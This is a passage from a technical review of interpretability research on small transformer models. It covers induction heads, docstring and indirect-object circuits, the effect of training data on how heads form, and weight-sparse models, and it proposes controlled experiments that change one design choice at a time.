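It could do so in several ways. It could find "size" in the definition and take the argument after it, or count the ":param" lines and take the third argument. It could also avoid arguments the docstring had already used. Heimersheim and Janiak are fairly sure the model uses the first two methods to some degree. They tested the first method alone by adding extra arguments to the definition, so that the other methods would give wrong answers. The model was then right in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent by chance. On average, the correct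 argument's logit was 0.5 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong argument.

They traced the circuit by activation patching on 50 prompts with randomly chosen words. The patched vectors came from prompts in which other random words replaced some of the arguments.

Patching showed where the model kept the information about "size" in the definition. Before layer 1 (counting from zero), it was at the word "size"; before layer 2, it was mostly at the comma that follows; and before layer 3, it was at "files". Patching individual heads then showed which ones moved it. In the list below, head 1.4 is head 4 in layer 1.

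1. At the comma after "size" in the definition, head 1.4 attends to "size" and copies information about it.
2. At "files", head 2.0 attends to the comma and copies this information again. The position of "files" now contains a sign that "size" is the argument before it.
3. At the third "param" in the docstring, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. It attends to "size", which followed the previous "param", and copies it. Head 0.2 probably supplies the information about preceding tokens that this requires.
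4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the "size" now stored at the third "param" with the sign at "files". They attend to "files" about twice as strongly as to the other arguments, and copy it to the output.

The last step resembles ordinary induction, but a comma separates the two arguments. A previous-token head at "files" could only copy the comma, so the model moves "size" forward in two stages.

To check the explanation, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads intact and overwrote the outputs of all the others.

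| Heads left intact | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The eight heads in the proposed circuit | 42 |
| The same, plus head 1.0 | 48 |
| The same, plus heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58 |
| All heads | 56 |
| All except heads 0.0 and 2.2 | 72 |

The eight heads account for about 64 per cent of the model's advantage over chance, and eleven heads do as well as the full model. The last row shows that two heads interfere with the task, so the model's weights can achieve more than the full model's 56 per cent. *Docstring official*, the documentation for code that reproduces the circuit, notes that this test patched whole heads rather than the specific connections between them. The test is therefore better evidence that these heads matter than that they are connected exactly as described.

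### Heads that depend on code and on the start token

Head 1.4 has two functions in this circuit. To test what determines its behaviour, Heimersheim and Janiak used short prompts in which the same token came before and after three random words. When the repeated token was "param", or a line break with six spaces, the head acted as an induction head. For a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon" or "oil", it attended only to the start token, which suggests it was inactive.

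This head works as an induction head mainly for tokens that matter in Python formatting. It would probably score low on the standard test, which uses repeated random tokens, even though the docstring task depends on it. Even this description is incomplete, because the head shows many more attention patterns on texts from the whole training mixture.

The circuit also relies on the start token. Both "load" and "size" follow a "param" in the docstring, so plain induction would attend to them equally, yet head 1.4 attends more to "size", the more recent one. Swapping the two words' position vectors changed this very little, but swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at the two words made head 1.4 attend more to "load".

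Head 0.4 gives nearly the same score to every token, which produces the position signal described earlier for a head that attends equally to everything. Here a trained attention-only language model uses that signal, so researchers can't assume that such models ignore position information that heads have added to the residual stream. The signal is also a reason these models may fail on text without a start token.

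A similar circuit might develop in any model trained on enough Python, but this model could be using head 1.4 for both tasks because it is small. It has few heads, and one-fifth of its training data is Python, where predicting punctuation and formatting correctly reduces the loss. Larger models may spread these tasks across more heads.

### How repetition affects induction heads

Induction heads are useful only if texts repeat themselves. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition a model needs, using two quantities:

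- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text with some other token after them.
- Reliability is how often the same token follows again.

In "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs Dursley run", with one token per word, the second "Mrs" and the second "Dursley" both count towards frequency, which is 2/6, or 0.33. "Dursley" follows "Mrs" both times, but "saw" follows the first "Dursley" and "run" follows the second, so reliability is 0.5.

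The researchers trained 60 two-layer GPT-2-style models on artificial text that used the word-pair statistics of real web pages, with a different combination of frequency and reliability for each. Whether a model formed induction heads depended on both, but more than twice as strongly on reliability. The boundary was approximately

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 10 per cent of tokens have occurred before, the same continuation has to follow about 37 per cent of the time, rising to about 89 per cent if only 1 per cent of tokens have.

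Code probably scores high on both measures, because variable names recur and often have the same punctuation after them. But Aoyama and colleagues didn't compare code with prose, and they derived the boundary from texts of only 64 tokens. They also note that splitting words into smaller tokens increases the number of repeated pairs, so the tokenizer can change the result for the same text.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied real training data. They used four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each training text z, they estimated its influence on an induction head with the formula

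influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the model's loss on the text z, f measures how well the head performs induction, and H is a matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The gradients are taken only with respect to the head's own weights. A text gets a high value if emphasizing it more in training should make the head better at induction.

The most influential texts were highly repetitive. They included XML, LaTeX, program code, database entries and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10 per cent of texts accounted for up to half of the total influence.

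To test the influence estimates, the researchers retrained the models around the time when induction heads normally appear. Ignoring the most influential texts, at most 10 per cent of the total, made the heads appear later, and duplicating those texts made them appear sooner. Ignoring or duplicating randomly chosen texts had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the data's composition affects when induction heads form, at least in small models.

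They then had a language model describe the patterns in the most influential texts and write programs to generate more examples. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores at the end of the training interval by about 10 to 16 per cent. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model raised the 160-million-parameter model's score by 9.8 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for patterns found with the larger model itself. Similar texts therefore probably help induction heads form in models of both sizes. But when the researchers added 100,000 examples to the smallest model's training, real texts worked better than synthetic ones, perhaps because the synthetic texts were too alike.

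In-context learning changed too. Chen and colleagues measured it by comparing the loss at token 500 with the average over the first 50 tokens, since a model that uses earlier text well should predict later tokens better. Data that strengthened the induction heads improved this score, and removing that data made it worse. They see this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that other factors could be involved. Repetitive text might also improve other ways of using the context, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the data affects in-context learning than that the heads do.

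The final induction scores were similar whatever the researchers removed or duplicated. Induction heads still developed even when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the texts during a short period. The Python in Nanda's mixture may therefore have affected when induction heads formed, but is unlikely to be the reason they exist.

Aoyama and colleagues got a different result when they reduced repetition in natural text throughout training. The induction heads became weaker, and at the lowest level of repetition they didn't form, but when they did form, the timing didn't change significantly. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues altered the data only for a limited period, so their models could catch up on normal data afterwards.

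These experiments suggest that induction heads may form later on Nanda's mixture than on The Pile, Pythia's training data. C4's filters remove nearly all LaTeX and XML, and CodeParrot's cleaning removes auto-generated files, so the mixture lacks many of the texts in The Pile that most promoted induction heads in Pythia. However, the repetition in ordinary Python could make up for this.

Few experiments have changed only the data. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that most earlier studies of induction either trained only on synthetic tasks or changed the architecture or training objective.

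### Comparing Nanda's models with one another

Nanda trained an older series of SoLU models on The Pile, so his models can be compared to look for effects of the training data. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models also differ in other ways. The details in the table come from TransformerLens.

| Comparison | What is the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, GELU and SoLU models with 1–4 layers | depth, initial weights, data and its order | presence of MLP layers, or their activation function |
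| SoLU models with 1, 2 or 4 layers, on C4 and Python or on The Pile | depth and activation function | data, 22 or 15 billion tokens, version of the training run |
| SoLU models with 6–12 layers, on C4 and Python or on The Pile | depth and activation function | data, 30 or 15 billion tokens, version of the training run |

The series on The Pile may also have different normalisation, because of the bug in Nanda's early SoLU code. Its parameter counts need checking too, because the documentation lists 13 million for each of the one-, two- and four-layer models. If all three are 512 wide and the figure excludes embeddings, it fits only the four-layer model.

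Researchers can partly correct for the difference in tokens by using an earlier checkpoint of the model trained on C4 and Python, taken at about 15 billion tokens. That checkpoint would still be partway through its training schedule, while the model trained on The Pile had finished. Batch size and context length also affect when induction heads appear. According to Aoyama and colleagues' fitted formula, doubling the batch size increases the number of tokens needed by about 55 per cent, and doubling the context length increases it by about 30 per cent.

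Researchers can use the SoLU models trained on The Pile to check that a finding doesn't depend on Nanda's mixture, because a head that appears in both models formed despite their many differences. But those differences also make it hard to tell whether the data caused a head to appear in only one model, so researchers can't use the comparison to measure the effect of adding Python.

The models with matched initial weights are better for finding causes. For example, the three-layer attention-only model can't do the docstring task but the three-layer GELU model can, so the MLP layers must have made the difference in this pair. A three-layer attention-only model might still learn the circuit from different initial weights or with more heads, since the circuit seems to need only three levels of composition.

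### The data of GPT-2 and current models

GPT-2's training data came from web pages, with no separate portion of code. TransformerLens lists the amount as about 22 billion tokens, the same as for Nanda's small models. GPT-Neo was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens from The Pile, including a good deal of code. A circuit found in GPT-Neo but not in GPT-2 could therefore result from the data rather than the architecture.

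Developers now include large amounts of code in training data so that models can write programs, and because training on code can also improve reasoning about ordinary text. In this respect, Nanda's mixture is closer to the data of current models than GPT-2's is. But it has only one programming language and few documents that mix code with explanation. Connecting the two is more useful for predicting text such as programming tutorials and forum answers, so a model trained on them is more likely to learn to do it.

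The evidence on repetition is also less certain for larger models. Chen and colleagues used their influence method to find the texts that appeared most influential in versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Retraining these models would have cost too much, so they could not test whether removing those texts would delay induction heads.

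## Results from simplified models compared with standard models

Small models usually differ from GPT-2 in several ways at once. A two-layer model may have no MLP layers, no biases, an unusual position scheme and different training data. If it solves a task differently from GPT-2, the comparison alone doesn't show which change is responsible. Studying each change separately and adding up the effects can also mislead, because some changes interact. For example, a key bias has no effect on attention in a model with standard positional embeddings, but it does in a model with rotary embeddings.

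### Indirect objects with two heads

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a model that does a symbolic version of the task with two heads in a single layer.

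The model has no MLP layers and no normalisation. Its residual stream is 8 wide, and its vocabulary consists of six names, a start token and a marker. Only 60 texts are possible. Each consists of the start token, two different names, one of the two again, the marker and the other name. For example, after "John Mary John" and the marker, the correct answer is "Mary".

With one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent. With two heads, it was always right. The first head attended about equally to the first two names, and its output pointed mostly along the sum of their vectors. The second head gave about half of its attention to the repeated name, and its output pointed mostly along the difference between the correct and the wrong name. If c and w are the vectors for the correct and wrong names, the total is

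(c + w) + (c − w) = 2c

An idealised version of this circuit would add the first two names and subtract the third, so that John + Mary − John = Mary. It would work for any number of names. It also helps explain why one head isn't enough. A head applies the same OV matrix to every token, with positive weights, so it can't add a name at one position and subtract it at another.

In the trained model, the second head also appears to attend to the correct name and ignore the first mention of the wrong one. Adhikari concludes that the head combines position with context to find the correct name. The attention formula rules this out for any given pair of names, because the query always comes from the same marker at the same position, and each key depends only on its own token and position. The third name therefore can't change how the head divides its attention between the first two.

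The pattern can still appear in an average over names. Suppose the head gives "John" nine times the weight of "Mary", and gives the third name ten times the weight it would have in the first two positions. Ignoring attention to the start token and the marker, the shares are:

| Names in the text | Correct name | First mention of the wrong name | Repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary John | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
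| Mary John John | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| John Mary Mary | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Mary John Mary | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

On average, the correct name gets more than three times as much attention as the first mention of the wrong one, although this head simply attends more to "John", whether or not that is the correct name. The trained model may likewise rely on a ranking of its six names. Every training batch contained all 60 texts, so no unseen pairs were left to test whether the model learned a general rule.

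GPT-2 small must handle names at varying positions. Its circuit relies on the signal about the repeated name described earlier, which Wang and colleagues suspected gives the distance between the two mentions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it indicates whether the repeated name's first mention came before or after "and". They replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the second mention with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra text before and between the mentions. When the name stayed on the same side of "and", this preserved 93 per cent of the logit difference, relative to a baseline of setting those outputs to zero. When the other prompt differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", it preserved 43 per cent.

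The symbolic texts contain no "and", and the names are always in the same places, so the small model does not need this part of GPT-2's circuit. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be complicated because those models have to learn many tasks. That is plausible, but the small model also differs from GPT-2 in depth, MLP layers, normalisation and vocabulary. Position information is the only design choice covered here that he varied by itself. When he retrained the two-head model without positional embeddings, it was right about 70 per cent of the time.

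He also trained a version with two layers of one head each. It is more like GPT-2, whose circuit also relies on both Q-composition and V-composition, in which a later head's values come from an earlier head's output. Subtracting the first head's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the values and 27 per cent for the keys. An accuracy near zero is worse than guessing between the two names, so the subtraction must have done more than hide which name was repeated.

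Training a 12-layer model with MLP layers and LayerNorm on the same 60 texts would help show whether the circuit is small because of the task or the architecture. If that model also relied on two heads, the task would be the likely reason.

### Letter sequences with a fixed period

In another experiment, a researcher trained one- and two-layer models on sequences in which a random block of six letters occurs four times. The models had four heads per layer and 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. They had no MLP layers, LayerNorm or biases, and added sinusoidal positions only to queries and keys.

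The researcher reported circuits that standard transformers don't have. The direct path from embedding to unembedding lowered the logit of the current letter, whereas in language models this path mostly captures which words follow which. Some heads attended to recent letters and lowered those letters' logits, and the researcher called these "anti-induction heads".

The data seems enough to explain this. If the six letters in a block are all different, ruling out the five most recent ones leaves only the correct answer, whereas ruling out five of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would barely narrow the options. The strategy fails when letters repeat within a block, as in AABBCC. On such sequences, the two-layer model's loss rose from 1.40 to 2.31.

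The fixed block length also means the next letter is always the same as the one five places before the current letter. A head can find it from position alone, and a one-layer model with smeared keys did roughly this. The task therefore doesn't require an induction head. The researcher didn't train a standard model on the same sequences, so the experiment can't show whether the missing LayerNorm, the missing biases or the position scheme had any effect.

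The comparison shows that models with similar losses can use different algorithms. The one-layer model with smeared keys had a loss of 1.24 on normal sequences, slightly lower than the two-layer model's. The researcher then gave both models two different blocks, such as XYZRST followed by ABCDEF, and measured the loss on two possible continuations.

| Model | Loss if the first block repeats | Loss if the second block repeats |
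|---|---|---|
| One layer, smeared keys | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Two layers | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The two-layer model assigned a high probability to the first block returning, while the other model assigned a slightly higher probability to the second block than to the first. A simplified model could match a standard one in loss and still differ from it just as much.

### Erased outputs in a four-layer model

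Nanda's four-layer GELU model belongs to a suite of toy models, but it differs from GPT-2 mainly in its size, its training data and its separate embedding and unembedding matrices. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a GPT-2-style model with LayerNorm and learned positional embeddings. The paper lists those embeddings among the contents of the residual stream before the first layer, so the model adds positional information in the standard way.

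They studied a head in the first layer whose output later heads remove. To measure how much of the head's output b remains in the residual stream a, they used the projection ratio

(a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is the residual stream's component in the direction of the head's output, divided by the length of that output. If the head writes (2, 0) and the stream is later (0.24, 5), the ratio is 0.24/2, or 0.12. On 300 training texts, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote and stayed there through the second layer. After the third layer's attention heads, the median ratio was 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to the original head's output, and together they removed a median of 91 per cent of it.

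Janiak and colleagues then subtracted the first head's output from the values of those six heads, and the median ratio stayed at 0.91. This is strong evidence that the later heads read the output and cancel it.

Direct logit attribution does not account for this cancellation, so it credits the first head with an effect on the logits and the later heads with an opposite effect. In a sample of 30 texts, the later heads cancelled about 61 per cent of the first head's apparent contribution.

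For example, after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" was 1.07 higher than for "top". Attribution suggested that the first head contributed to this preference. But replacing the head's input with unrelated text hardly changed its attribution, so the head wasn't using the words about the cupboard. The same held for three other prompts. Four other heads with high attributions did depend on the text.

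On these tokens, the head adds nearly the same amount whatever the prompt, much like a bias. Averaging over prompts with different correct answers cancels this contribution, and Janiak and colleagues recommend doing so alongside activation patching.

They examined a single head in a single model and left open whether the result generalises. The erasing neurons in Rushing and Nanda's self-repair study are related, but they belong to MLP layers. If components erase outputs to free space in the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues speculated, this should also happen in GPT-2 small, because its heads and neurons have 46,080 output dimensions in total and share a stream of 768. The same measurements and interventions would work on GPT-2 without modification.

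### Attention features in three models

Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on attention layers in Nanda's two-layer GELU model, GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma-2B. They joined the outputs of all heads in a layer, before multiplication by W_O, and decomposed the resulting vector into features. They then judged 30 random features per layer, mainly by reading texts that activated them.

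| Model | Average number of active features | Loss recovered (%) | Interpretable features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer GELU model, second layer | 12 | 87 | 83 |
| GPT-2 small, each of 12 layers | 3–21 | 76–99 | 60–97, average 80 |
| Gemma-2B, one layer | 90 | 75 | 66 |

Loss recovered is 100 per cent if replacing the attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged, and 0 per cent if the reconstruction is no better than replacing the output with zeros. The interpretability figures are rough because the samples are small. The exact 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 65 to 94 per cent for the two-layer model and 47 to 83 per cent for Gemma, so the two models may not differ in interpretability.

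Three kinds of feature appeared in all the models. Induction features each predict one particular token by induction. For example, one in the two-layer model responds when a token that was followed by "board" the first time appears a second time. Local context features respond to properties of the nearby text, such as the current sentence being a question, and high-level context features respond to the topic of the text. Gemma-2B has rotary positions and RMSNorm, so attention layers seem to write these kinds of information in models with quite different designs. The result is weaker evidence about how the layers compute this information, because the autoencoders decompose the layers' outputs and don't explain the QK circuits.

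One finding from a small model did not carry over to GPT-2 small. In a two-layer attention-only model, earlier work found that both induction heads it studied respond to matches longer than one token. Kissane and colleagues found that two heads in GPT-2 small have different roles. On repeated random tokens, head 5.1 had an induction score below 0.3 when one preceding token matched and above 0.7 for longer matches, while head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one matching token.

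They confirmed this on real text by changing one token so that a longer match became a single-token match. The average score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. GPT-2 small has more heads, which may let them specialise, but it also has MLP layers and different training data. Nobody has trained the intermediate models that would show which difference matters.

Heads with several functions occur in larger models as well as small ones. Head 1.4 in the docstring circuit has at least two functions. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues found only 14 of 144 heads whose ten most strongly associated features were all closely related. Head 10.2 both copies digits and helps to complete web addresses. Removing it hurt performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer.

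### Circuits in weight-sparse models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

The researchers chose RMSNorm partly because it leaves zeros in the residual stream at zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so it turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into a multiple of (3, −1, −1, −1). RMSNorm's learned weights could also be folded into the neighbouring matrices without increasing the number of nonzero weights, because multiplying a zero weight leaves it at zero. Folding LayerNorm also involves centring the matrices, which would have made many of the zero weights nonzero.

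The models differ from GPT-2 in other ways too. Most have eight layers, a width of 2,048 and heads of size 16, with no positional embeddings. A separate table adds logits that depend only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common word pairs. The training data was Python code generated by GPT-4 models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15 when every other node was fixed at its average value. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar overall loss.

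The main drawbacks of sparse models are therefore their size and the computation they need. With the same total number of parameters, a sparser model has a higher loss. A larger sparse model can make up for this, but training and running it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes this as a challenge.

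The clearest circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects opening quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

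The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges in total, so a researcher might find this circuit without knowing the task. The circuit that counts nested brackets is harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and components the researchers left out of the description add 1,217 more.

The bracket circuit uses a head that attends about equally to every token, like the one that creates a position signal in the docstring model. The head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text, so the result depends on the text's length. In 10 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but in 40 tokens, two give 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that long nested lists would make the model close only one bracket, and they did.

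### Linking sparse models to dense ones

Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. This is some evidence that they count brackets in a similar way, although long nested lists might be difficult for other reasons. Gao and colleagues also found that the same tokens tend to be hard for sparse and dense models. The correlation was about as strong as that between two dense models with different random seeds. But the letter-sequence models show that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar circuits.

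A more direct method trains a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention and MLP layer, a learned map called a bridge converts the dense model's internal vector into the sparse model's, and another converts it back. The researchers also run hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and train the sparse model to make the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's.

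They then changed one channel in a four-layer sparse model from its value for a double quotation mark to its value for a single one. When they used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridge can be used to find directions that control the dense model's behaviour, but not that the dense model computes those directions in the same steps as the sparse model. The sparse model had been trained to imitate this dense model, so an independently trained sparse model might correspond to it less well.

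Another approach is to train a dense model further to make its attention sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that circuits in GPT-2 before and after this training overlapped by about 40 to 50 per cent. The training evidently reorganised the circuits rather than just removing unimportant connections.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared dense models with versions in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The models had eight layers and learned to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important heads or groups of connections in each model, then divided the number of entries two lists shared by the number of distinct entries across both, so two lists that share eight entries score 8/12, or 0.67.

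| What they compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Heads, with ties broken by head number | 0.67 |
| Heads, with ties broken at random | 0.03 |
| Groups of connections | 0.16 |
| Groups of connections, random baseline | 0.16 |

Many heads had equal scores, so the high overlap between heads came from the rule for breaking ties. The overlap between groups of connections was no better than chance. This doesn't prove that the models use different algorithms, since two models can implement the same algorithm with different heads. In one pair of examples, Sheng and Fu describe a similar path from attention to the output that runs through different components.

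Both the dense and sparse models were switched from RMSNorm to LayerNorm between two stages of training. The switch may have affected the sparse models more, because LayerNorm turns zeros in the residual stream into nonzero numbers.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights in OpenAI's sparse coding model, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an understandable function, a far larger share than in the dense ones. By this measure, weight sparsity makes models easier to read but also less like the models researchers ultimately want to explain.

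### Switching one choice at a time

A controlled test could start from a four-layer version of GPT-2, trained on web text, with MLP layers, standard positional embeddings, LayerNorm and biases. Five other versions would each change one thing:

- add position vectors only to queries and keys
- remove normalisation
- remove the biases, including those in LayerNorm, which can stand in for the others
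- remove the MLP layers
- replace a fifth of the web text with Python code

Folding and fixing the scale factor don't change what the model learns, so they don't belong on this list. Researchers can apply both to every trained model and measure the errors directly.

Changing one thing at a time can miss interactions. Suppose that moving the position vectors and removing LayerNorm each make induction heads form 0.2 billion tokens earlier, but that together they make them form 1.5 billion tokens earlier. Each change would look minor when made alone to the standard model, but undoing either one in a model with both would delay the heads by 1.3 billion tokens. The test should therefore include a fully simplified model and five versions of it that each restore one standard feature. With five random seeds for each of the 12 designs, this takes 60 models, compared with 160 for every combination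 of the five choices.

Training each design with several random seeds shows how much circuits vary when the design stays the same. Without this, a researcher can't tell whether a difference between circuits comes from LayerNorm or from the initial weights. Comparing models at equal loss, as well as after equal training, would also help because some designs learn more slowly.

Circuits in separately trained models should be compared by intervention, because head numbers do not correspond between models. For induction, a researcher could run the two path-patching tests described earlier, one on the induction head's keys and one on its queries, and measure the share of the head's attention that each test removes in each model. If these shares differ more between designs than between seeds, the design affects the algorithm.

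Loss would be a poor measure of how these simplifications affect interpretability. Gao and colleagues tested design choices one at a time and found that leaving out positional embeddings made little difference to the loss. Yet when they supplied learned positions through separate channels that layers could read but not write, attention patterns became sparser and easier to interpret. They also tested biases and attention sinks separately, but judged most of these changes by loss.

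The closest example of a systematic design concerns a different choice. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories with the same random seed and data order, varying only the width of the MLP layers and the number of neurons that could be active at once. They scored neurons by how well a language model could predict, from a short description, when each neuron would be active; guessing scores 0.5. With eight active neurons per layer, the score was 0.87, compared with 0.67 for a model of the same width without the limit. The 95 per cent intervals don't overlap, so limiting activity clearly made this model's neurons easier to describe. But they used only one seed, so it is unknown how much the result varies between training runs, and they didn't compare circuits across the designs.

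For the other choices, researchers have done parts of the test:

| Choice | Closest experiment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | *Deconstructing Positional Information* removed heads under several schemes | synthetic task |
| Normalisation | *Sparsity Moves Computation* removed components with and without RMSNorm | arithmetic, not language |
| Biases | Namazifar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with and without key biases, three times each | only key biases, compared by loss |
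| MLP layers | Nanda's matched models, compared on the docstring task | one training run each |
| Python code | Aoyama and colleagues varied the amount of repetition in natural text | no switch between web text and code |
| MLP activity | Korznikov and colleagues varied width and the number of active neurons | one seed, no comparison of circuits |

None of these experiments combines natural text, several seeds and an intervention that identifies the algorithm. A well-equipped laboratory could run a test that combines all three. In Olsson and colleagues' survey, 5 billion tokens were enough for induction heads to form. Training 60 small models on that many tokens each would take 300 billion tokens, less than twice the roughly 170 billion that Korznikov and colleagues used for their 35 models.
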